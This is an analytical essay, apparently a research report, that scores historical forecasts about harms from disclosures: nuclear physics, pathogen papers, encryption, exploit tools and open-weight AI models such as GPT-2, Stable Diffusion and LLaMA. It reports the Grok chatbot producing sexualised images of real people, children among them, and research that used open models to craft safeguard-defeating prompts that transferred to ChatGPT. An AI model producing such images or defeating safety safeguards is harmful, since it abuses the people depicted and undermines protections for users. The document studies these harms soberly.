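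The charity warns that its totals depend partly on where its analysts look. It adds that open video models released in 2025, which quickly became popular with offenders, may have contributed to the rise in videos. Its analysts have seen offenders move from still images to video, but the charity doesn't record these shifts. Reports from children, a separate source of evidence, also rose. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software.

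### What open weights added

Sexual deepfakes existed before Stable Diffusion. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. But deepfakes took more time and skill to make then, and the leading hosted image generators of 2022 tried to block nudity and the faces of real people. So open weights probably caused most of the increase in AI-made sexual images in the first two years or so after Stable Diffusion's release.

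Grok, a hosted chatbot built into the social network X, complicates this account. In early January 2026, people asked it to undress women in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images in nine days and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images, classified with the help of AI, to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group did not check the prompts or whether the people shown had consented, so its total includes an unknown number of images that harmed nobody.

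The Grok case shows that abuse on this scale doesn't require open weights. Grok was a hosted service with weak safeguards, so people could use it without installing anything, and it already had an audience on X. X could also change the service, and it restricted the feature on 14 January, although Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the separate Grok app continued to undress people in images.

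Downloaded models are harder to withdraw. In May 2025 Civitai, the site that hosted most of the deepfake models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Within weeks users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to another site.

The marginal harm of open weights has changed since 2022. It is smaller for images of adults whenever a popular hosted service lets users make the same images. But it is probably still large for images of child abuse, because companies that host models have strong legal reasons to block and report such images, and an offender who works offline avoids both.

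### LLaMA and the warnings about fraud

Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive about the model's potential for spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. Meta chose to publish Llama 2 the next month, and Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, told the BBC that such models were in many ways "quite stupid".

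The senators were right about what criminals would want. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to make their messages more engaging and less obviously written by non-native speakers. Losses reported to the FBI's internet crime centre rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024. The centre doesn't record how much of those losses involved AI, and fraud was growing quickly before LLaMA.

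Very little of this evidence concerns LLaMA, partly because misuse of a downloaded model is harder to see and partly because criminals had alternatives. WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in mid-2023, was reportedly based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and many scammers used ChatGPT. The leak may have made fraud cheaper for some people, but no one has shown that it made much difference to the total amount of fraud.

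A clearer case, involving disinformation, came later. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, had moved from OpenAI's models to its own altered versions of Llama 3. Open weights gave the network a tool that no American company could switch off. CopyCop had already been producing articles with hosted models, so it gained reliability more than a new ability. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found a similar willingness to switch among some banned groups, which appeared to use several companies' models.

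By 2026 the original LLaMA was obsolete, and the dispute was by then about far stronger open models. The 2023 warning was correct about the types of misuse but, on present evidence, overstated the harm that this leak would add. Clegg's reassurance was fair for Llama 2 but is not evidence about the safety of later models.

### The 2024 elections

Forecasters expected AI to do more political damage in 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. In January the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. US officials gave similar warnings. Defense One (2024) reports that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, said AI might have played a critical role in Slovakia's election of September 2023. A fake recording of a party leader discussing vote-rigging had spread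 two days before the vote. The leader's party lost, but nobody has shown that the recording caused the loss.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University had made the opposite forecast in March 2023, days after the LLaMA leak. They argued that making text cheaper to produce would change little, because propagandists had never lacked false stories and the hard part was getting people to see and believe them.

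The results mostly supported Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2024 OpenAI described several influence campaigns that had used its models, and The Record reports that none scored above 2 out of 6 on a scale of how far such campaigns spread. Meta later said that AI-made content was less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated that year. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. In the best-known American case, a consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The consultant had paid a magician to make the recording with a hosted voice service, not an open-weight model.

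OpenAI and Meta reported on their own products and could count only the campaigns they found. Reach is also an imperfect measure of influence in a close election. Even so, a large effect should have left more evidence than this, and the forecasts of serious disruption in 2024 were overstated. Such forecasts may prove more accurate in later years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, in experiments, AI-written content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing, and that real-world manipulation is documented but not yet widespread.

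### Harms that few people foresaw

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI's review of two years of offering GPT-3, reports that misuse differed from the company's forecast. OpenAI had expected political disinformation and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers to make fake articles harder to write, but the limit had little effect on misuse. The company stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model, including spammers promoting dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies, two uses it had planned little for.

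Many early objections to Stable Diffusion's training data concerned the use of artists' work, and both a group of artists and Getty Images sued Stability AI in early 2023. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found a worse problem, which had further harmed abused children before anyone misused the model. They found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, the public collection of image links from which the model's developers had drawn the training data.

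Open language models also helped people attack closed ones. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used models derived from LLaMA to develop prompts that defeated safeguards, and found that many of the same prompts worked on ChatGPT. Both developers and attackers could then study the weakness, the same problem raised in the older debate over disclosing software flaws. The senators' letter had warned only of direct misuse of the leaked model.

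OpenAI worried in 2019 about a flood of machine-written text. Much of that text has come from people who wanted advertising revenue or a finished essay, rather than to deceive voters or steal passwords. Teachers and editors now spend a good deal of time dealing with it, and neither side in the GPT-2 dispute gave these uses much thought. Few people predicted how often the intended victims of fraud would use the same tools. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI found that people used its models to identify scams three times as often as to create them, though that ratio counts conversations and doesn't measure how much money either group gained or saved.

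## How often each side was wrong

The combined verdicts from the five fields show which errors were common, although the totals depend on how a scorer reads vague forecasts. In the tables below, a forecast is too high if it claimed more harm than the release seems to have added, and too low if it claimed less. "Mixed" means the forecast was right on one important point and wrong on another. "So far" marks a verdict that later events could easily change. The early outcome is what had happened within about five years.

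Nine disputes were about catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or the spread of weapons that could cause them.

| Dispute | Warning | Reassurance | Early outcome | Outcome by late 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission neutrons, 1939 | Mixed | Too low | Bomb research in several countries | No German bomb, but nine countries have nuclear weapons | Medium |
| Gas centrifuge, 1960 | Mixed | None about harm | No bomb made with centrifuges | Pakistan built bombs and Khan supplied others | Medium |
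| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Too high | About right | No known use | No known use | Medium |
| Mousepox, 2001 | Too high so far | Right so far | No known misuse | No known misuse | Low |
| Poliovirus, 2002 | Too high | About right | No known misuse | No known misuse | Medium |
| Milk supply, 2005 | Too high | About right | No known misuse | No known misuse | Medium |
| 1918 virus, 2005 | Too high | About right | No known misuse | No known misuse | Medium |
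| H5N1 in ferrets, 2012 | Too high so far | Right so far | No known misuse | No known misuse | Low |
| Horsepox, 2018 | Too high so far | Right so far | No known misuse | No known misuse | Low |

The other nine were about everyday harms such as break-ins, fraud and image abuse. For convenience, these harms include the loss of intelligence that the NSA feared.

| Dispute | Warning | Reassurance | Early outcome | Outcome by late 2026 | Confidence |
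|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key papers, 1977 | Too high | About right | Slow adoption abroad | Agencies often get around encryption | Medium |
| Strong encryption for the public, 1991 | Too high | Too low | Police solved most of the cases studied | Ransomware and unreadable wiretaps | Medium |
| Phone encryption, 2014 | Mixed | Too low | One in seven US wiretaps unreadable | Fewer reports of child abuse material | Low |
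| SATAN, 1995 | Too high | About right | No visible surge in break-ins | No known lasting harm | Medium |
| Exploit instructions, 2001 | About right | Too low | A worm based on published code | Attacks start sooner when exploit code is public | High |
| Metasploit, 2003 | Unclear | Unclear | Testers and criminals both adopted it | Net effect unknown | Low |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Too high | Mixed | Spam and scams, mostly from other models | More of the same | Medium |
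| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | About right | Too low | Sexual images of real people | Hosted services make them too | High |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Too high | About right | Little fraud traced to it | Propagandists use later open models | Low |

The tables omit the Smyth Report, whose main critic changed his mind, and the botulinum sequence, which the researchers withheld. They also omit Mirai and the stolen NSA exploits, because nobody could argue about those releases beforehand.

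### Counting the errors

| Forecasts about harm | Too high | Too low | About right | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Reassurances about catastrophe | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Warnings of everyday harm | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reassurances about everyday harm | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The tally only weakly supports the conclusion that warnings exaggerated catastrophe while reassurances played down everyday harm. Warnings were too high in seven of the nine disputes about catastrophe and five of the nine about everyday harm. If both kinds of warning were equally prone to exaggeration, a gap at least this wide would arise by chance about three times in ten. Reassurances were too low in one of the eight disputes about catastrophe and four of the nine about everyday harm. That difference is also within the range of chance, and reassurances were not wrong in most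 of the disputes about everyday harm.

The figure of seven also depends on reading each warning as a prediction that harm would follow. Only the government's case against *The Progressive* predicted harm outright. In the other six disputes, critics said that a paper could help an attacker or made an attack easier, and the absence of attacks doesn't refute that. If only outright predictions count, one catastrophe warning was too high, rather than seven out of nine. The everyday score also depends on how warnings are judged. The harms that people expected from GPT-2 and LLaMA did arrive, mostly through other models. A scorer who didn't ask how much harm each release added would count three everyday warnings as too high instead of five.

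Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, met similar difficulties when trying to measure the accuracy of old forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but this could have come true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and hardly anyone in the 18 disputes gave a probability either.

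Forecasts with numbers and deadlines, such as those of new nuclear states, are better evidence that people overclaim catastrophe. The Graham–Talent commission's 2008 forecast could be read in more than one way. But when the commission repeated the warning in 2010, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation noted that it now described an attack that would "fundamentally change the character of life for the world's democracies". The ricin letters of 2013 did not have that effect, so the 2010 version was wrong and the center's criticism was right.

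Most of the overclaims by advocates of openness were about benefits. SATAN didn't get most sites repaired, the ferret papers didn't lead to earlier detection of H5N1, and the horsepox vaccine remains unlicensed. Advocates of openness were also too sure in 1939 and 1960 that secrecy couldn't work. Advocates of restriction seldom forecast the harm restriction would do, so they have fewer errors of this kind on record. But nobody on their side seems to have warned that weak export-grade encryption would still endanger browsers in 2015.

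### What twelve quiet releases can prove

Twelve of the disputes concerned a single release that is now more than ten years old. None of the twelve has led to a known catastrophe of the kind that critics feared. If each had the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none would be

(1 − p)¹²

The probability of seeing no catastrophes falls to 5% when *p*, the share of such releases that cause one, is about 22%. At the usual 95% standard, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than that. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 releases without a catastrophe.

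Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate instead of an upper limit. After *s* events in *n* trials, it puts the chance of an event in the next trial at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

which here is 1/14, or about 7%. The rule assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible before anyone looked at the record. Few people believe that about catastrophes. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and it lowers the estimate to 1 in 26. With so little data, the starting assumption matters about as much as the evidence.

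The choice of cases matters too. SATAN could hardly have caused mass deaths, so including it makes the record look more reassuring than it is. Only seven of the twelve led critics to fear a catastrophe: the 1939 neutron measurements, the hydrogen bomb article and the five biology papers from 2001 to 2012. (The gas centrifuge is not among the twelve, because that dispute was about a whole technology rather than one release.)

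The 1939 neutron measurements could also be counted as a case in which publication caused harm. They were part of the physics behind the American bombs that killed more than 100,000 people in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But Szilard had feared a German bomb, and open publication probably brought the American one forward by months at most. It is therefore reasonable to keep the count of such cases at zero, though others could judge this one differently.

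| Releases counted | Catastrophes | Upper limit (95%) | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% | 1 in 14 |
| 7 | 0 | 35% | 1 in 9 |
| 12 | 1 | 34% | 1 in 7 |

### Famous disputes are not a random sample

People rarely argue over papers that look harmless, so the tally over-represents releases that seemed dangerous. This makes the lack of catastrophes stronger evidence that ordinary publications are safe. But the tally leaves out secrets that governments and researchers kept, such as detailed weapon designs, and these may be the most dangerous knowledge. The record therefore can't show what would have happened if everyone had published everything.

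Reviews of warnings in other fields show how much the choice of cases can affect how accurate warnings appear. For their book *Warnings*, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism adviser, and R. P. Eddy studied people who had foreseen disasters and been ignored. A 2017 Shelf Awareness review of the book counts seven such case studies. But a collection of correct warnings can't show how often warnings are wrong, or whether people who gave false alarms had the same traits as those who were right.

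According to MIT News, Clarke believes that officials tend to dismiss dangers that have never occurred before, and that people with a sound warning invite other experts to prove them wrong. Szilard did this, and so did Hans Bethe, who debated the hydrogen bomb article with a well-informed critic and was probably wrong. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) credits Clarke and Eddy with choosing better warnings than most people would, but doubts that they explained how they did it.

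The public often makes the same selection by checking forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), a statistical paper, points out that always predicting calamity is then a worthwhile strategy, because nobody counts the false alarms.

Two counts of environmental and health alarms reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, forecasting researchers who doubted the case for action on climate change, looked for past alarms similar to the one about global warming. In *The Global Warming Alarm*, they accepted 26 of 71 suggested cases and judged that none of the alarming forecasts was accurate. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2013) called the study interesting but flawed.

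Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reviewed 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms and agreed about only four. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. This rule excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no regulator had restricted the vaccine, although the scare led many parents to refuse it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the count labelled many highly uncertain risks as real.

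Hansen and Tickner's rule would count at most one of the seven exaggerated warnings of catastrophe as a false alarm, because only *The Progressive* faced a government order not to publish. Green and Armstrong's approach would probably count all seven. Quoting a single rate of false alarms therefore requires choosing a definition, and that choice may determine the rate.

### Precautions that may have prevented harm

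Nearly all the disputed releases went ahead in full, so these warnings are less likely than those in most debates about risk to look exaggerated because people acted on them.

Some warnings may seem exaggerated only because later precautions prevented the harm. DNA companies now screen many orders, which may have stopped someone from using the papers on poliovirus, the 1918 virus, H5N1 or horsepox. If screening prevented harm in all four cases, the number of exaggerated warnings falls from seven to three, leaving those about the hydrogen bomb article, mousepox and the milk supply. That assumption is generous, since there is no public evidence that screening has stopped an attack based on any of these papers. If screening did work, it worked while the papers were freely available, which is an argument for screening as much as for secrecy.

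### Late and hidden harm

Several outcomes looked much worse at the long horizon than at the early one, including those for centrifuge secrets, encrypted wiretaps and machine-written text. No dispute in the tables clearly moved the other way, partly because harm that has already happened can't be undone. Early verdicts are therefore biased towards underestimating harm.

By a rough calculation, allowing for delayed harm could raise the 95% limit from 22% to about 36%. Suppose that releases that cause a catastrophe do so after 30 years on average, with a constant chance each year. Such a release from 2014 would have had only about a one-in-three chance of showing its effect by now, while one from 1939 would have had a 95% chance. Given the ages of all twelve releases, the absence of a catastrophe so far is about as much evidence as it would be from seven releases observed for ever. The 30-year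 average is a guess, but the delay would have to be much shorter for the problem to disappear.

Concealment has less effect on the count of catastrophes. A government can hide a weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did, but an epidemic that killed a million people would be noticed even if nobody agreed on its cause.

Everyday harms are easier to miss, which biases the tally in favour of reassurances, most of all for downloaded AI models.

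### Disputes that share a cause

The formula for twelve releases assumes that they are independent, but five of them are biology papers from 2001 to 2012. If these caused no attacks because few terrorists have both the skill and the wish to start an epidemic, then that one fact explains all five results, and the fifth paper adds little evidence beyond the first.

Statisticians handle this by reducing the number of cases. If releases come in groups of average size *m*, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation *r*, the effective number is roughly

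n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The twelve releases come from four fields, so *m* is 3. With a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as six independent releases, and the upper limit rises to 39%. If releases in the same field always turn out the same way, the twelve count as only four, and the limit is 53%. Nobody can measure the correlation when every outcome is zero, so these figures only illustrate how much it could raise the limit.

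The same caution applies to the count of exaggerated warnings. Someone who believed in 2002 that terrorists were close to making biological weapons would have been wrong about every later biology paper for the same reason. Six of the seven errors about catastrophe may be one mistake that critics repeated.

### One catastrophe against many false alarms

Advocates of restriction can accept the whole tally and still argue that it misses the point, because one catastrophe could do more harm than all the false alarms combined. Suppose that restricting a release would cost *F* in lost benefits, that a catastrophe would cost *C*, and that the restriction would prevent a share *e* of the catastrophes. Restriction is then worthwhile if

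p × e × C > F

For example, if a restriction costs $100 million and would prevent half the catastrophes, and each catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the restriction is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.02%. Warnings could be false 4,999 times in 5,000 and still be worth heeding. Ruling out a risk that small would take about 15,000 releases without a catastrophe, and the tally includes only twelve.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is credible. If no possible record could count against restriction, advocates need some other reason to think that *p* is above 0.02% for one paper and not for another, such as evidence about who could use it. Restriction can also contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a vaccine, and the calculation should include that risk. The argument is also about what to do, so it doesn't justify exaggerating the risk. *Time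 preference effects in forecasting* (2026) makes this point about experts who overstate risks in the name of caution, noting that a cautious person can take the safe option and still use an unbiased estimate.

The logarithmic score suits rare disasters better than the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between forecasters who badly underestimate the chance of something that then happens. If one forecaster said 5% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores would be 0.90 and 0.998, although the second thought the event fifty times less likely. Their logarithmic scores, which are −ln(p) when the event occurs, would be 3.0 and 6.9. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes for this reason.

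In 1997, nuclear specialists estimated an average 5% chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within ten years, while the other forecasters estimated 13%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better, but a single attack would have reversed the ranking.

Nobody could score the most extreme forecasts if they came true. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, observe that apocalyptic forecasts have no prior history and "are observed only in their failure". We should therefore expect every such forecast we can score to have failed, whether the true risk is large or tiny.

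Until a forecast's date passes, people have to judge it by its arguments. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic will permanently wreck humanity's prospects by 2100. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks*, reviewed the supporting arguments and found familiar facts about laboratory escapes, the Soviet bioweapons programme and cheaper biotechnology, but very little to show how those facts lead to a figure of 1 in 30. Thorstad adds that the Soviet programme, despite its size, apparently never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

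Readers of the essay replied that the risk by 2100 includes whatever amateurs may be able to do in 2085, and nobody could have evidence about that yet. They also objected that Thorstad uses COVID-19 as a typical pandemic when the concern is far deadlier ones. Both replies are fair, but they explain why evidence is scarce without providing any. Thorstad has shown that the figure lacks support, but not that it is too high.

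### Whether specialists overstate threats in their own field

Specialists have reasons to give high estimates of harm. *Time preference effects in forecasting* argues that an expert who misses a disaster is blamed more harshly than one who raises a false alarm. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect scrutiny only after extreme events gain by exaggerating the risk. People who worry more about a risk may also be more likely to specialize in it and to answer surveys about it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts on AI risk, acknowledges that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more concerned than their colleagues.

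The largest study of security officials suggests that forecasting errors also come partly from habit. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 officials from more than forty countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. The officials were overconfident in both directions, but more so when they thought a statement was likely to be true. Two minutes of training noticeably improved their answers.

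These were quick replies to survey questions, mostly about present facts such as military spending, so they don't show how wrong a careful forecast of a rare attack would be. People recruited online did about as badly on the same questions, which suggests that such errors are common among people generally, not just security experts.

Direct comparisons with other forecasters reflect less badly on specialists. Tetlock and colleagues found that nuclear specialists exaggerated the spread of nuclear weapons less than generalists did. Miller (2021) examined nearly 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% of the testable ones were correct, and that accuracy improved greatly after early failures. According to an analysis at Good Authority, British and US intelligence on the spread of nuclear weapons was well over 90% accurate.

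Those figures seem to conflict with Yusuf's history of pessimistic forecasts because they cover a different kind of forecast. Most countries are not trying to build a bomb at any given time, so an analyst who judges them one by one can often be right by predicting that a country won't build one. Muehlhauser warns that a high success rate may mean only that the questions were easy. A forecaster who predicts the total number of nuclear states is judged only on that total, so the easy cases don't raise the success rate.

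Specialists give higher probabilities than superforecasters for the worst outcomes. In the Open Nuclear Network survey *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, the median specialist gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had both groups argue about such threats for four months in 2022, with rewards for persuasion, and neither changed the other's mind much.

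The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of that tournament's shorter-term questions and found superforecasters and specialists about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports that the superforecasters, who were the less worried group, did so by more. These results can't show which group is right about catastrophe, but they give little reason to discount specialists' forecasts automatically.

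## From the historical record to a forecast about open-weight models

To turn the record into a forecast, a forecaster chooses a comparison group of past cases, takes its base rate (how often the outcome occurred in that group) and adjusts the rate for known differences. They then state the result so that someone else can score it.

The right forecast depends on the decision it will inform, so it helps to identify that decision first. A hospital deciding how much to spend on backups needs to know how many attacks to expect, whatever tools the attackers use. But a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to know how much harm publication would add, which could be small even in a year when attacks double.

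### How open-weight models compare with earlier releases

Five features of a release affect how easily someone can turn it into harm.

| Field | Tool or description | Skill still needed | Scarce materials | Can defenders patch? | Speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Description | Very high, and a large industry | Yes | No | Decades |
| Biology | Description | High, much of it tacit | Some | Sometimes, with vaccines or drugs | Years |
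| Cryptography | Papers, then free programs | Little, once programs existed | No | No, but police find ways around it | Decades |
| Software | Both | Little for finished tools | No | Usually, within weeks | Months |
| Early AI models | Tool | Little | No | Rarely | Months |
| Open-weight models in 2026 | Tool that can also teach | Depends on the task, and falling | Only for physical weapons | Software flaws, yes; the published model, no | Months |

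Releases clearly added harm when they did the hard part for their users, required no scarce materials and exploited a weakness that defenders were slow to fix. Mirai, EternalBlue and Stable Diffusion all fit this pattern. The disputed nuclear and biology papers left far more of the work to their readers. The pattern is partly hindsight, since anyone who picks features after seeing the outcomes can find some that fit.

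No earlier field matches open-weight models on all five features, and the best match depends on how the model is used, so each use needs its own forecast. A capable model is close to a finished attack tool for someone breaking into computers. Someone planning a biological attack would still need a laboratory and materials, so for them the model is more like a library with a tutor.

Open-weight models also improve much faster than most of the earlier technologies. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) calls it surprising that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, given their developers' much greater computing power. It adds that Chinese developers of open models focus slightly more on benchmark scores, so the scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. A forecast therefore needs to specify which generation of models it covers.

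### Whether lessons from software disclosure apply to AI

Software has the largest record, and it is fairly reassuring, so a forecast about open-weight models depends heavily on whether the lessons from software apply to AI. Shevlane and Dafoe warned in 2020 that they don't apply directly. They had noticed that people who published language models after GPT-2 used arguments from software security to justify it. For example, Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to copy GPT-2, criticised OpenAI for delaying release by several months when security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

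Shevlane and Dafoe reply that a month suits software because patches are quick, but other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems used in offices and apartment buildings, and the only complete fix was to replace the systems. Publishing a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build better protection against a nuclear attack. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which are even harder to change than locks. Fraud with a cloned voice works because people recognise one another by voice, and no company can change that habit with a software update.

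Shevlane and Dafoe also doubted that detectors would make up for this. Grover's developers found that once the detector for their 2019 model, which wrote fake news articles, had filtered out the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to catch. Anyone with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They did not weigh benefits outside security, such as scientific progress, so this is not a complete case against publishing.

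Hall and colleagues present the security community's case for openness. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals the whole system. Security researchers have since extended this idea, arguing that a flaw exists whether or not anyone writes about it, so relying on secrecy gives an owner false confidence, and that a published attack teaches other designers what to avoid. Hall and colleagues think AI would benefit from the same scrutiny, particularly systems that people can't avoid, such as those that make automated decisions about them. They accept that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack, and object only to relying on secrecy. They also cite Bruce Schneier's caution that open code is safer only if people study it and developers fix it promptly.

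The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Kerckhoffs was writing about the design of a defence. A good lock should hold even if burglars have its plans, but that doesn't mean everyone should have a machine that picks locks. Publishing a model's weights helps outsiders find faults in the model, as Hall and colleagues would expect, but it can also give attackers a tool to use against third parties, who may gain nothing when someone repairs the model.

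Events since 2020 support Shevlane and Dafoe on fraud and faked images, where detectors are still unreliable and nobody has found a fix. The lessons from software apply better to models that find software flaws, because a defender can run the same model and fix the flaws it finds.

### Tacit knowledge

The main reason to expect less harm from biology papers than from attack tools is that using the papers requires tacit knowledge, such as knowing what a healthy culture looks like or which step probably went wrong when an experiment fails.

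Hands-on experience mattered even to a government programme with the resources of the Soviet bioweapons effort. In the 1980s officials moved production of an anthrax weapon from Sverdlovsk to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant had the written procedures, ample money and trained staff, but it still needed several years, and specialists who had experience with the weapon had to come and work there. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists, argues that such knowledge belongs to teams as much as to individuals, and that secrecy makes it harder to pass on.

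Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, with no known deaths. But its sarin attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed more than 20 people, although its plan to make the gas in huge quantities failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members, considered the lack of tacit knowledge an important reason for the biological failures. Another reason was that the cult used a vaccine strain of anthrax that doesn't cause the disease, a mistake that showed a lack of ordinary knowledge as much as a lack of skill.

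An AI model that tutors and troubleshoots could supply some of what these groups lacked. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from CNAS, a Washington think tank, that AI's ability to troubleshoot failed experiments could help non-state groups acquire biological agents sooner. The concern is reasonable, because much of the visiting specialists' job at Stepnogorsk was to explain failures. A model trained on a vast number of scientific texts may also have learned advice that no single manual contains.

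A secretive group could also ask an open-weight model for help without outsiders knowing, because the model can run on the group's own computers. Aum could not consult outside experts without risking exposure.

A model can work only with what the user tells or shows it, and a novice may not notice the detail that matters. It can't give anyone manual skill, obtain materials or keep a frightened team together for several years. So AI probably supplies the part of tacit knowledge that an expert could explain over the telephone, and much less of the rest. The size of each part has to be measured, which researchers can do by giving novices harmless laboratory work with and without a model's help.

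The choice of comparison group depends on why the biology papers led to no attacks. If it was because few people had the skill, their record is little help in forecasting harm from a technology that supplies skill. If the main reason was that few people want to start an epidemic, the record remains a good guide.

### How the base rate depends on the comparison group

The table estimates the chance that a release leads to serious harm that would not otherwise have happened, based on five comparison groups in the historical record. The last column uses Laplace's rule, which keeps a small group from producing an estimate of exactly 0% or 100%.

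| Comparison group | Cases | Harmful cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws published in 2016–18 | 25,159 | 921 (any recorded attack) | 4% |
| Disputed releases over ten years old | 12 | 0 (catastrophes only) | 7% |
| Disputes over everyday harm | 9 | 2 | 27% |
| Disputed AI models | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| Leaked tools that automate an attack | 2 | 2 | 75% |

The highest rate is about 20 times the lowest. Part of the range comes from counting different things as harm, since a recorded attack on one company is far less serious than a catastrophe. Selection also contributes to the range. The last group consists of Mirai and EternalBlue, which are in the record because they did so much damage, while many leaked tools that nobody used are missing.

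Someone who wants a high or low number can find a group that provides it. The best protection is to choose the group before calculating its rate, and to report the rate for at least one reasonable alternative. If two groups seem equally suitable and their rates are 7% and 27%, the forecaster should say so rather than present the average, 17%, as a finding.

The choice of unit matters as much as the choice of group. For a rapid series of similar models, a rate per year makes more sense than a rate per release, because each new model adds only a little to what its predecessors already offer. Strong open-weight models now arrive "every few weeks", according to the summary of a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025). That could mean 20 a year. At a 7% chance of catastrophe each, the expected number would be 20 × 0.07 = 1.4 catastrophes a year, which is absurd given that there have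 been none. The 7% figure mostly reflects the uncertainty left by having only twelve cases.

Another comparison group is the technologies that people once expected terrorists to adopt. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, argues that many of those threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

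This history supports low estimates for exotic weapons, but it gives no reason to expect terrorists to ignore AI, since chatbots are cheap, accessible and easy to adapt. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, said in interviews that they had begun using AI years earlier. However, using AI in everyday operations is very different from building a biological weapon with it.

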